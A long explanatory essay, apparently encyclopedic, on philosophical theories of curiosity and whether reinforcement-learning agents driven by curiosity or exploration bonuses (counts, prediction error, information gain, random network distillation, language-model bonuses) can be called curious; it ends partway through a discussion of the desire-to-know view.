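# Philosophical accounts of curiosity and whether agents driven by reward bonuses can be curious

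## What curiosity, questions and reward bonuses are

Curiosity is an interest in finding things out, often for its own sake, that leads people to ask, look and try. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that all human beings by nature desire to know, and psychologists now ascribe curiosity to many other animals. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, collects reports of it in monkeys, birds, rats and octopuses, and of a rudimentary form in fruit flies. Even when rats are neither hungry nor thirsty, they will cross a painfully electrified floor to explore new ground.

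Since the early 1990s computer scientists have also used the word "curiosity" for a kind of reward they build into learning programs. A program that learns from rewards learns little when its task rarely provides them, so researchers often add a second reward, which the program generates internally when it encounters something new, surprising or instructive. This extra reward is a *curiosity bonus*, and a learning program whose behaviour it has shaped is a *bonus-driven agent*. Whether such an agent is literally curious depends on what curiosity is, and there is no agreement on that.

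### A room with a box, a coin machine and a lamp

Rival accounts of curiosity are easier to compare if they all face the same case. Imagine a room with three things in it.

The first is a sealed box containing one ball, which is equally likely to be red or blue and never changes colour. Nothing else in the room gives a clue to the colour, but anyone who opens the box sees it at once. A visitor who has not looked inside has exactly one *bit* of uncertainty, the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

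A coin machine stands next to the box, and each press of its button flips a fair coin. The result of a flip also carries one bit, but it doesn't help predict the next one. A visitor who has pressed the button a thousand times still guesses the next result correctly only half the time. Her uncertainty about the next flip is *irreducible* because it comes from chance in the world, and more data would not remove it. Her uncertainty about the ball is *reducible*, since one look would end it.

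The lamp has a button too. Suppose the lamp lights at every third press (any rule of similar difficulty would do). A newcomer guesses badly at first, picks up the pattern after about five presses, and makes no mistakes after that.

The coin machine and the lamp resemble two examples by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which Nagel discusses. A television screen full of random white noise is extremely rich in information in the technical sense, because no earlier frame helps to predict the next one. A permanently dark room offers almost no information. Schmidhuber suggests that a curious agent would find both boring because neither leaves it anything to learn. The noise contains no pattern, and the agent learns the darkness immediately. The coin machine is like the noisy screen, and after about the fifth press the lamp is like the dark room.

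### Attitudes and their contents

Anna believes that it is raining, Ben hopes that it is raining, and Carla wonders whether it is raining. Philosophers distinguish the *attitude* in each of these states of mind, which is the kind of state (believing, hoping or wondering), from the *content*, which is what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) sets out the usual formula, "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false.

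Attitudes towards propositions fall into two broad groups, the belief-like and the desire-like, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the division by direction of fit. A belief should fit the world. If Anna believes it is raining and the sky is clear, she has made a mistake and ought to change her mind. A desire has the opposite direction of fit. If Ben wants rain and the sky is clear, he has made no mistake, and the world would have to change for him to get what he wants.

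In English, a person believes *that* it is raining, but wonders *whether* it is raining or *when* it will stop. "Curious" takes question clauses, as "wonder" does, while "know" takes both kinds. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, treats this grammar as evidence, though not proof, that the contents of curiosity and wondering are questions, while the contents of belief are propositions. But having a question as its content is not enough to make a mental state curiosity. As she points out, someone can fully understand the question "What time does the lecture start?" without caring about the answer.

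### Questions as sets of answers

A question, in this sense, is the content that an interrogative sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* distinguishes this content from the sentence itself and from the act of asking, and philosophers mostly reserve the word "question" for the content. A creature could therefore have a question without ever putting it into words.

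A common model, due to the philosopher C. L. Hamblin, treats the content of a question as the set of propositions that count as possible answers. If the ball can only be red or blue, "What colour is the ball in the box?" is the set {the ball is red, the ball is blue}. Both count as answers, although only one is true. The question also presupposes that there is a ball in the box. Someone who opens the box and finds it empty learns that this presupposition is false, which on most theories corrects the question without answering it.

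Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof refined the model in 1984 by counting only complete answers. These exclude one another and between them cover every possibility, so a question divides the possibilities into cells, with one cell for each answer. Take the ball and the next flip of the coin together. There are four possibilities, which we can write RH, RT, BH and BT (red or blue, heads or tails):

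- *What colour is the ball?* divides them into {RH, RT} and {BH, BT}.
- *How will the next flip land?* divides them into {RH, BH} and {RT, BT}.

Both lines contain the same possibilities, and the questions differ only in how they group them into cells. Answering a question means saying which cell contains the actual world. If the four possibilities are equally likely, a visitor who learns the colour narrows them to two. This reduces her uncertainty by one bit, which is her *information gain*.

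"Possible answer" is a technical term, and theories define it differently. Hamblin would accept "Paul is coming" as an answer to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?", whereas Groenendijk and Stokhof require the full list, such as "Only Paul and Nina are coming". Some questions clearly don't require a full list. In *Curious to Know*, Haziza (2022) gives the example of someone who is curious where she can buy an Italian newspaper and only needs to know of one or two shops.

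The possible answers to "What rule does the lamp follow?" all have the form "The lamp follows rule *x*", with indefinitely many ways to fill in the *x*. Friedman discusses a similar question, what the earth's core is made of. Nobody could list all the possible answers, and a person without the concept of sulphur cannot consider an answer that mentions it, yet she can understand the question and suspend judgment about it. It seems she can also be curious about it. So the set of answers is the theorist's description of the question, and a curious person need not have that set in mind.

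### Curiosity when nothing is happening

A state of mind is *occurrent* while it is active, and *dispositional*, or standing, when a person has it but it isn't active. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* uses the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. She may be thinking about how cute birds are, but she still believes it when she turns to her tax return.

Drucker (2022), in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, argues that a person can be curious about something without wondering about it. In his example, a teacher notices a gash on a friend's hand while rushing to enter grades before a system shuts down. She is curious how it happened but has no time to wonder about it. Drucker and Friedman both treat wondering as an activity because it takes time and attention. On Friedman's view, curiosity is a state that can last a lifetime without leading to any investigation.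 Drucker also argues that a person can wonder without being curious. Someone who has mislaid his phone passes the time by working out whether the word "power" is Germanic or Romance in origin, though he is not really curious about it and any other topic would have done.

If both cases are sound, behaviour is an imperfect guide to curiosity. A visitor who spends an hour at the lamp may be curious about the ball the whole time, but repeatedly pressing a button does not settle whether a person or a machine is curious about what the button does.

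### Metacognition

The thought "the ball is red" is about a ball, while the thought "I don't know what colour the ball is" is about the thinker's own knowledge. The second thought is an example of *metacognition*, cognition about one's own cognitive states. A desire to know the colour is usually understood as metacognitive too because, as Haziza explains, it is a second-order state, a desire about a state of knowing. An animal with no concept of knowledge seemingly could not have such a desire, and much of the philosophical dispute about curiosity depends on whether that is right.

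How much metacognition requires is an open question. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metacognition* (2015) reports that many researchers now find the definition "thinking about one's own thinking" too narrow, because it covers only reflective judgment. Monkeys and young children have no concept of knowledge but can still assess when to be confident. The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens give a less demanding definition, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They split cognition into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. The meta level *monitors* the object level through feedback and *controls* it by sending commands. This scheme doesn't require words or concepts, so it at least allows that a fairly simple animal, or a program, might have metacognition.

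### Reinforcement learning and the bonus

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving behaviour by trial and error. Barto (2012) describes the standard setup in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions based on what it observes. Learning adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to more reward become more frequent.

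The agent's objective is the total reward it can expect over the future, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step contributes 0.81 to the return. The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on, which is why an agent may learn to take a step that brings no immediate reward. Some agents also have a *world model*, a component that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The *prediction error* is the difference between that prediction and what the agent then observes.

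The theory's mathematics does not settle whether an agent wants or enjoys anything, and two of Barto's warnings matter for comparing agents with minds. He warns that the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, so the mechanism that produces the reward can be outside the agent but inside the same robot or animal. He also prefers the term "reward signal", because psychologists use "reward" for things such as food that bring an animal back for more, whereas the number in the theory is closer to the output of a brain's reward system.

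It also places almost no limits on where the number comes from. Researchers can therefore add a bonus and leave the rest of the learning process as it was:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

Suppose the task doesn't involve the lamp, so pressing its button earns a task reward of 0. Let the weight be 0.5, and let the bonus grow with prediction error. If the first press earns a bonus of 0.8, the total reward is 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the agent has a reason, in the thin sense that the theory allows, to press again. Once the world model has learned the lamp's rule, the error and the bonus both drop to zero. At the coin machine the errors never stop, so the agent keeps receiving this particular bonus. With a weight of 0, the bonus has no effect and the agent is an ordinary one. Researchers can also leave out the task reward, so that the agent learns only from the bonus.

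### The word and the thing

In 2017 Quanta Magazine reported on an agent of this kind at the University of California, Berkeley, which learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* from prediction error, without points from the game. Pressing "down" did nothing, and the agent soon predicted this perfectly, so the bonus for pressing it vanished. Pressing "up" had varied effects, so it kept producing a bonus. The agent got about halfway through the first level, where crossing a gap required 15 or 16 exact actions in a row. It died there every time, and once it had learned to predict its death, it could gain no further bonus by going on.

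Pulkit Agrawal, one of the Mario agent's designers, described curiosity as "a kind of reward which the agent generates internally on its own". His colleague Deepak Pathak said the word means only a model that leads an agent to explore efficiently in the presence of noise. If that is the meaning, the Mario agent was curious by definition. But the neuroscientist Paul Schrater thought the system had less to do with the intuitive concept of curiosity than with motor learning and control.

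Psychological research cannot settle this dispute yet. Kidd and Hayden (2015) complain in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity* that their field has no widely agreed line between what is curiosity and what is not. Nagel finds that some researchers define curiosity by knowledge, others by information, and a few by both.

Philosophical accounts of curiosity fall into four families, which differ on what makes a visitor curious when she reaches for the lid of the sealed box. On the *desire-to-know view*, she is curious if she desires to know what colour the ball is. On the *question view*, she must have a motivating attitude whose content is the question "What colour is the ball?" and does not mention knowledge. A third family treats curiosity as an *epistemic emotion*, a feeling, like surprise or doubt, about what a person knows or does not know. The fourth treats curiosity as a basic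 drive. On one version of this account, the *motoric view*, she needs only a state that makes investigating the box attractive, and she does not have to represent a question or knowledge.

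## How exploration bonuses are computed

Suppose a bonus-driven agent, rather than a human visitor, reaches for the lid of the sealed box. The account of curiosity it could satisfy depends partly on what its bonus measures. Some bonuses grow with how rarely the agent has been in a situation, others with how badly it predicted what it would see, and others with how much its uncertainty fell. These quantities rise and fall together in many environments, but not with the coin machine.

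### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has been in a situation, or has tried a particular action there:

bonus = β / √N

Here β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first press of the lamp's button earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. An agent's margin of error about an action's results shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. The bonus is therefore roughly proportional to how wrong the agent might still be.

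Counts are of little use when the agent rarely sees the same thing twice. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and action together take 26 numbers to describe. Even if researchers divide the range of each number into only ten intervals, a table of counts needs 10²⁶ entries, and almost all would stay at zero.

Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns a probability to every screen an agent might see in a video game. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability that the model gives the same screen immediately afterwards. Then

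pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting of a screen raises the model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice before. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because a model that barely changes must already have learned from many similar screens. In the game *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time. It then rose with the true count but stayed well below it.

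### Prediction error

A bonus can also be based on *surprise*, which, unlike a count, depends on what the agent expected to happen. If the agent's world model gave probability p to what it then observed, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, an outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. Programmers usually use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations instead, which is equivalent, up to scaling and an added constant, if the world model's uncertainty always has the shape of the same bell curve.

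Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, designed the bonus behind the Mario agent. They were worried about agents that see through a camera, and they imagined one watching leaves move in a breeze. It could never predict every pixel, so it would go on earning a bonus for watching leaves that make no difference to it. Their module predicts only a filtered version of the image:

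1. An encoder turns each image s into a shorter list of numbers, its *features* φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes the encoder, which comes to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A *forward model* takes the current features and the action, and predicts the features of the next image, s′.
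4. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted features φ̂(s′) and the actual ones, multiplied by a constant:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The leaves don't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to retain information about them. Pathak and colleagues concluded that their agent would receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable situations.

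That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can also set off the noise itself, as it does at the coin machine, where this kind of bonus never runs out. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents then took far longer to learn the way to the goal, including those whose features came from an inverse model like Pathak's, although some eventually reached it reliably.

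*Random network distillation* removes the chance element by changing what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The *target* network starts with random weights and never changes, so it turns each observation x into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers f(x). The *predictor* network learns to reproduce that list from the observations the agent has collected so far. The bonus is the predictor's error:

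bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target network's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor's error in matching them is useful because neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. A large error therefore indicates an unfamiliar observation. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more of these examples it received, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit. A perfect predictor would match the target on every input, so its error could not reveal unfamiliar ones, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

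The agent at the coin machine only ever sees two pictures, heads and tails. After enough presses, the predictor reproduces the target's output for both, so the bonus fades even though the next flip is no easier to guess. Random network distillation is therefore more like a count than a measure of surprise. Its prediction error is about the target's output, not about what an action will lead to.

### Information gain

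Information gain concerns the agent's uncertainty about a set of hypotheses. Write Θ for whichever hypothesis is true and H for *entropy*, the average surprise in bits of finding out. The gain that the agent can expect from an observation is

expected gain = H(Θ) − E[H(Θ | observation)]

H(Θ) is the agent's uncertainty now. E[H(Θ | observation)] is the uncertainty it will have left afterwards, averaged over the observations it might make. Information theory gives a second way of writing the same quantity:

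expected gain = H(observation) − E[H(observation | Θ)]

In this form, the bonus is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that noise would still cause if the agent knew the true hypothesis.

After the observation, the agent can also calculate how far its beliefs actually moved. It multiplies each hypothesis's new probability by log₂(new/old) and adds up the results. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the old beliefs to the new. If the ball is red, the probability of red goes from 0.5 to 1, and the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

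An exact calculation is rarely possible when the hypotheses are all the settings of a large neural network, so VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) approximates it. Houthooft and colleagues give each weight of the world model a bell curve of possible values instead of a single number. After each action, the agent calculates how far the bell curves would shift if the network learned from the resulting observation. The bonus is this shift multiplied by a constant. They also show that, under an idealised assumption, the bonus closely matches compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves by finding a shorter description of its past.

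VIME was tested on simulated control tasks with very rare rewards. In one, a car got a reward only when it escaped from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error bonus also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached it in most cases.

### The room in numbers

For the box and the lamp, surprise and information gain are equal at every step, because each hypothesis determines what the agent will see. Opening the box yields 1 bit of each, but only the first time. Suppose the agent starts with eight equally likely rules for the lamp and needs about five presses to identify the right one. Those presses yield 3 bits in total, since log₂ 8 = 3, and later presses yield nothing.

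Each flip of a coin that the agent knows to be fair yields 1 bit of surprise but no information gain, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin. Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know the chance of heads, p, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its uncertainty about the first flip is again 1 bit. If it knew p, its uncertainty would be −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which averages 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, over all values of p. The expected information gain from the first flip is therefore 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits.

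| What the agent does | Count bonus (1/√N) | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the box for the first time | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Opens it again | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses the lamp's button for the 100th time | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin it knows to be fair for the 100th time | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Flips a coin of unknown bias for the first time | 1 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Flips that coin for the 100th time (if it is in fact fair) | 0.1 | about 1 bit | about 0.007 bits |

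The count bonus depends only on how often the agent has pressed, so it is the same for the hundredth press of the lamp and the hundredth press of the coin machine. For a second look at a ball that never changes colour, the bonus is still 0.71.

Information gain shrinks quickly, although it looks like the best measure of learning here. By the hundredth flip of the coin with unknown bias, it has fallen to about a fortieth of its first value, while the count bonus has fallen to a tenth. Bellemare and colleagues prove, for a broad class of models, that the gain from an observation is at most 1 divided by its pseudo-count. Kolter and Ng had already shown in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. An agent that follows only its immediate information gain may therefore stop exploring too early, even though the bonus measures exactly what it has learned.

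### Before and after the outcome

A bonus for what the agent has learned is different from an estimate of what it stands to learn. In the box example the two are equal, since the expected gain and the actual gain are both 1 bit. They differ for the coin of unknown bias. If the first flip lands heads, the expected gain from the second flip is about 0.20 bits. The actual gain is only 0.10 bits if the coin lands heads again, because the agent already thought heads more likely, and 0.38 bits if it lands tails. After the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the two possible gains average out to the expected 0.20.

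VIME, Pathak's module and random network distillation all calculate the bonus after the outcome, because they need the observation that the action produced. The bonus then changes the policy, which guides later choices. An agent of this kind that has never opened a box has not yet received a bonus for opening one. If it reaches for the lid, it does so by chance or because boxes resemble things that earned it a bonus in the past.

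An agent could instead calculate the expected gain of each available action and choose the action with the highest expected gain. Faced with the box and a coin it knows to be fair, it would expect 1 bit from the box and 0 from the coin, so it would open the box, even on its first day. Houthooft and colleagues note that this is possible when the agent can update its beliefs exactly. Because it usually can't, they add the gain to the reward after each step and use reinforcement learning to find actions that tend to produce more gain.

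A count-based bonus can be computed before or after the agent acts. An agent can look up how often it has tried an action before trying it again, and one of the classic methods that Bellemare and colleagues build on adds β/√N, where N is that count, to the value of each action before the agent chooses. After long training, agents of both designs may behave alike, but only an agent that makes its estimate in advance has a number representing how much it would learn from opening the box before it opens it. That agent is a stronger candidate for curiosity on an account where curiosity involves registering one's own ignorance.

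### Agents with nothing but a bonus

In most applications the bonus is added to a task reward, which makes it hard to tell how much of the agent's behaviour the bonus explains. In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues removed the task reward. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used game scores only to measure performance. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn to stay alive from that signal alone.

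They compared several ways of turning the screen into features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with features from an inverse model, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels, whereas the Mario agent of 2017 had never finished the first.

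Some of the behaviour looked purposeful. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the player keeps the ball in play. An agent that runs out of lives returns to a full wall, which it can predict well, so it learns to avoid losing. When one agent controlled both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

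In some games the agents did worse than random play, which is already a low bar. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents' successes were partly due to how games are designed. Designers make progress bring new things to see, so a bonus for unpredictable screens happens to reward progress. The scores therefore show that the bonus can produce competent play in games designed for exploration, but not that an agent was trying to find anything out.

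### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test for exploration bonuses was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure while avoiding deadly traps. Its first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions produce a reward only about once in half a million steps.

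Bellemare and colleagues' agent, trained with a pseudo-count bonus, learned within 50 million frames to move reliably through 15 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points, when most published agents scored close to zero. Two years later, Burda and colleagues gave agents about two billion frames each. Their agents averaged 8,152 points with a random network distillation bonus, 2,497 with no bonus, and only 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. An average human player scores 4,753. The agents rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, which made it impossible to predict which side of the doorway they would be on after the next step.

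The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even agents trained with the random-network bonus and no game reward found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. The results on other games were mixed. In *Pitfall!* the agents collected no positive rewards with or without the bonus, while people average 6,464 points.

When an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began to do dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect that these situations are hard to reach, so the agent has rarely seen them and the predictor still predicts them poorly. The agents also seldom learned to save their keys. The level has six doors and only four keys, and the last room lies behind two doors, so a player has to leave two easier doors shut. The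 bonus encouraged the agents to explore what was nearby, but it gave them too little incentive to carry out such a long plan.

### Bonuses in the training of language models

Researchers still use random network distillation. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) adds it to the reward of a standard control algorithm, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) treats it as a natural baseline for newer methods. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models.

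Many language models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model receives a reward for correct ones. The model can settle too early on one way of solving problems and stop trying others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists bonuses for novelty or curiosity among the remedies, but reports that exploration comes mainly from the randomness with which a model picks its next word. Some methods encourage that randomness. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), for example, gives extra credit where the model's next word is least predictable, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) favours variety among whole solutions.

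Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, set out to use "the model's own intrinsic sense of curiosity". They first tried counting. A program summarised each solution as a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could hardly tell them apart. They then turned to a bonus that depends on how improbable the model's own solution was:

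B = −(1/T) Σ log π(word t | the problem and the words before it)

T is the number of words (strictly, word fragments), and π is the probability the model gave each one, so B is the solution's average surprise per word. To stop the model from writing strange text for its own sake, they cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the cap is 0.25. A right answer with B = 0.4 then earns 1.25, and one with B = 0.05 earns 1.05. Wrong answers with the same B values earn −0.75 and −0.95, so the penalty is largest for wrong answers the model gave high probability.

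Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on a four-billion-parameter model with four sets of maths problems. The average score rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with thirty problems, the model solved 48.5% of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts, up from 41.9%, a difference of about two problems. The improvement depended on taking the bonus away again. The average rose when they kept the bonus's weight high at first and then dropped it abruptly, but stayed at 48.2 when they kept the weight constant throughout training.

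The bonus also had the useful side effect of keeping the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In ordinary training, this difference disappeared over time.

These gains are modest and come from a single small model. The bonus behind them measures how unusual the model's own output was, not how much the model found out. A visitor to the room doesn't know the ball's colour, but an agent given this bonus there would earn extra reward for an action it seldom takes, whether or not that action revealed the colour.

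The other bonus from Dai and colleagues comes closer to measuring uncertainty about a fact. Up to sixteen predictors estimate how much reward an unfinished solution will earn, and the bonus is the spread of their estimates, a form of ensemble disagreement. With sixteen predictors, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 under a different training algorithm. The spread shrank as training continued and was larger for problems from outside the training set. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this bonus matches a count bonus, so it can replace a count without anyone having to decide when two solutions are the same.

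## Curiosity as a desire to know

An agent can earn any of these bonuses without wanting to find anything out. On the traditional philosophical account, wanting to find out is all there is to curiosity. Haziza defends this desire-to-know view, as Nagel does, and he begins with its simplest form:

*S is curious about Q if and only if S desires to know Q.*

S is a person or an animal, and Q is a question, such as what colour the ball in the box is. Haziza intends "if and only if" as an identity, so curiosity and the desire to know are the same state. Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, instead holds that curiosity causes the desire to know when the curiosity is strong enough.

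The definition combines two claims, that curiosity is a desire and that only knowledge satisfies it. Haziza supports the first by listing what curiosity shares with desires: it moves people to act, it varies in how intensely they feel it, a perceived lack triggers it, and satisfying it is rewarding. He can think of no other kind of state with all these features. Anger comes close, but he thinks nothing satisfies it. Revenge might, so the contrast is less clear than he suggests. To support the second claim, he points out that "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game" sounds incoherent. Other philosophers think that true belief or understanding satisfies curiosity, which is a separate dispute.

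### Repairing the simple version

Someone can want to know something without being curious about it. A visitor who will earn ten pounds for reporting the colour of the ball wants to know the colour, but she may not be curious about it. Haziza gives the example of someone who wants to know how many stairs a building has only because his boss sent him to count them. People can also want what they already have. A visitor who has looked in the box may be glad to know the colour and want to go on knowing it, but she is no longer curious.

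Friedman offers a case of the opposite kind. You are standing in front of a box, and knowing what is in it would kill you at once. You may be very curious about the contents, yet you don't want to know.

Haziza's refined definition is meant to handle all three cases:

*S is curious about Q if and only if S has a some-things-considered intrinsic desire to come to know Q.*

An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, which excludes the visitor who only wants the ten pounds. *Coming to know* is a change from ignorance to knowledge, so nobody can be curious about what they already know. A *some-things-considered* desire is one that other desires can outweigh. A dieter who turns down chocolate still wants it, and you still want to know what is in the deadly box, even though you want to live more.

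### Being curious to open the box

English speakers also say that someone is curious *to do* something, and Haziza builds a new argument on this usage. It sounds contradictory to say that Ann is curious to see her brother's new apartment but doesn't want to see it. So being curious to do something seems to be a kind of desire to do it.

Haziza argues that a person is curious to do something if and only if there is some question whose answer she wants to know by doing it. For example, Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting, and she goes to see it. A few days later she wants to see it again for pleasure, but she isn't curious to see it, since she knows what it looks like. Similarly, "I'm curious to go to sleep" is an odd thing to say, but it makes sense if the speaker has a strange new experience every time she sleeps.

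"I'm curious to know who won" seems to report the same state as "I'm curious who won". But "I'm curious to guess who won" sounds wrong, even though people often want to guess. We should expect this if curiosity aims at knowledge, because guessing the winner is not a way of knowing who won.

All this is evidence about the English word "curiosity" and its equivalents in languages such as French and Hebrew. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts that people often express curiosity as wanting to know, but it distinguishes this common-sense picture from what curiosity really is. How people talk cannot settle what goes on in a rat, but it does provide a test. A bonus-driven agent is curious to press the lamp's button only if it wants to press it in order to know something. If it just wants to press the button, it is like Ann going back to enjoy the painting.

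### Wondering without wanting to know

Drucker describes a man who passes the time with the etymology of "power" and seems to wonder about a question without wanting to know the answer. Drucker says that the man isn't curious either, so the case is not a counterexample to Haziza's definition. It would be a problem for someone who thinks that wondering is also a desire to know.

In *Wondering as Appetitive Desire*, Deigan argues that wondering is a desire like a craving. People often set off cravings for the sake of something else. Someone who plays a game only for fun and exercise acquires a real urge to win once it starts, and a bored man can give himself a brief appetite for an answer he didn't care about a minute earlier. But incentives don't directly produce cravings, which explains why money doesn't make people wonder. A woman who will receive a million dollars if she learns who won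 a race wants to know who won, but she may not wonder about it.

*Wondering and Epistemic Desires* replies more cautiously that the man, who considers the "-er" ending and remembers the French "pouvoir", is at least disposed to understand the question better, even if he will give up long before he knows the answer. On this account, wondering requires a desire to improve one's position on a question, which need not be a desire to know. This fits Drucker's description better than Deigan's reply does, since Drucker's man does not care at all whether he finds out.

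### The argument from metacognition

The main argument against the desire-to-know view concerns animals. Haziza finds it in Friedman and in the philosopher Peter Carruthers:

1. A desire to know represents knowing.
2. Many animals cannot represent knowing.
3. Those animals are curious.
4. So curiosity is not a desire to know.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the view has to reject at least one of them.

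Monkeys and pigeons will give something up to learn whether a reward is coming, even when they can do nothing to affect it. Haziza asks why this behaviour should be evidence that they are curious but not that they want to know. If a person behaved like this, we would say both that she was curious and that she wanted to know. We also say that a cat wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about what the cat itself perceives. He therefore thinks the argument from animal curiosity begs the question, because it assumes that curiosity is less demanding than a desire to know.

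*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* has a partial answer, since its case for curiosity in monkeys rests on neural evidence as well as behaviour. In primates, the neural mechanisms that make new information rewarding also make other things rewarding. But a defender of the desire-to-know view can accept that monkeys find information rewarding, which is what this evidence shows. Some researchers already describe monkeys in that view's terms. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016), a study of monkeys' eye movements, defines curiosity as "the intrinsic desire to know". Nagel (2023), in *Lecture 2*, interprets the phrase modestly, to mean that curious creatures in some sense want knowledge for its own sake, and not just because it helps them get things like food.

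Whether animals can represent knowing depends on what representing it requires. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, it is controversial whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such. Yet Carruthers accepts that curious animals monitor what they know and respond appropriately to their own ignorance. Haziza thinks they must, because otherwise a cat could not explore an unfamiliar room and stop once it knew the room. If so, these animals can detect whether they know something without having a concept of knowledge.

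Haziza argues that if an agent can consistently detect whether something is the case, and acts in a way that reliably brings it about when it isn't, the agent can have mental states with that content, whatever concepts it has. On this view, detecting its own ignorance and reliably removing it is enough for a cat to be able to desire to know.

Without a restriction, this principle would also cover a thermostat, which detects whether a room is at 20 degrees and, if it isn't, turns on the heating until it is. Haziza limits his principle to agents, so he needs an account of agency that includes the cat and excludes the thermostat. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* raises a related difficulty by comparing curiosity to hunger. The function of hunger is to make an animal take in nutrients, and nutrients end it. But a hungry animal need not represent nutrients. It may simply want to eat *that*. Similarly,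 the function of curiosity could be to make an animal gain knowledge, and knowledge could end it, without the animal representing knowledge as a goal.

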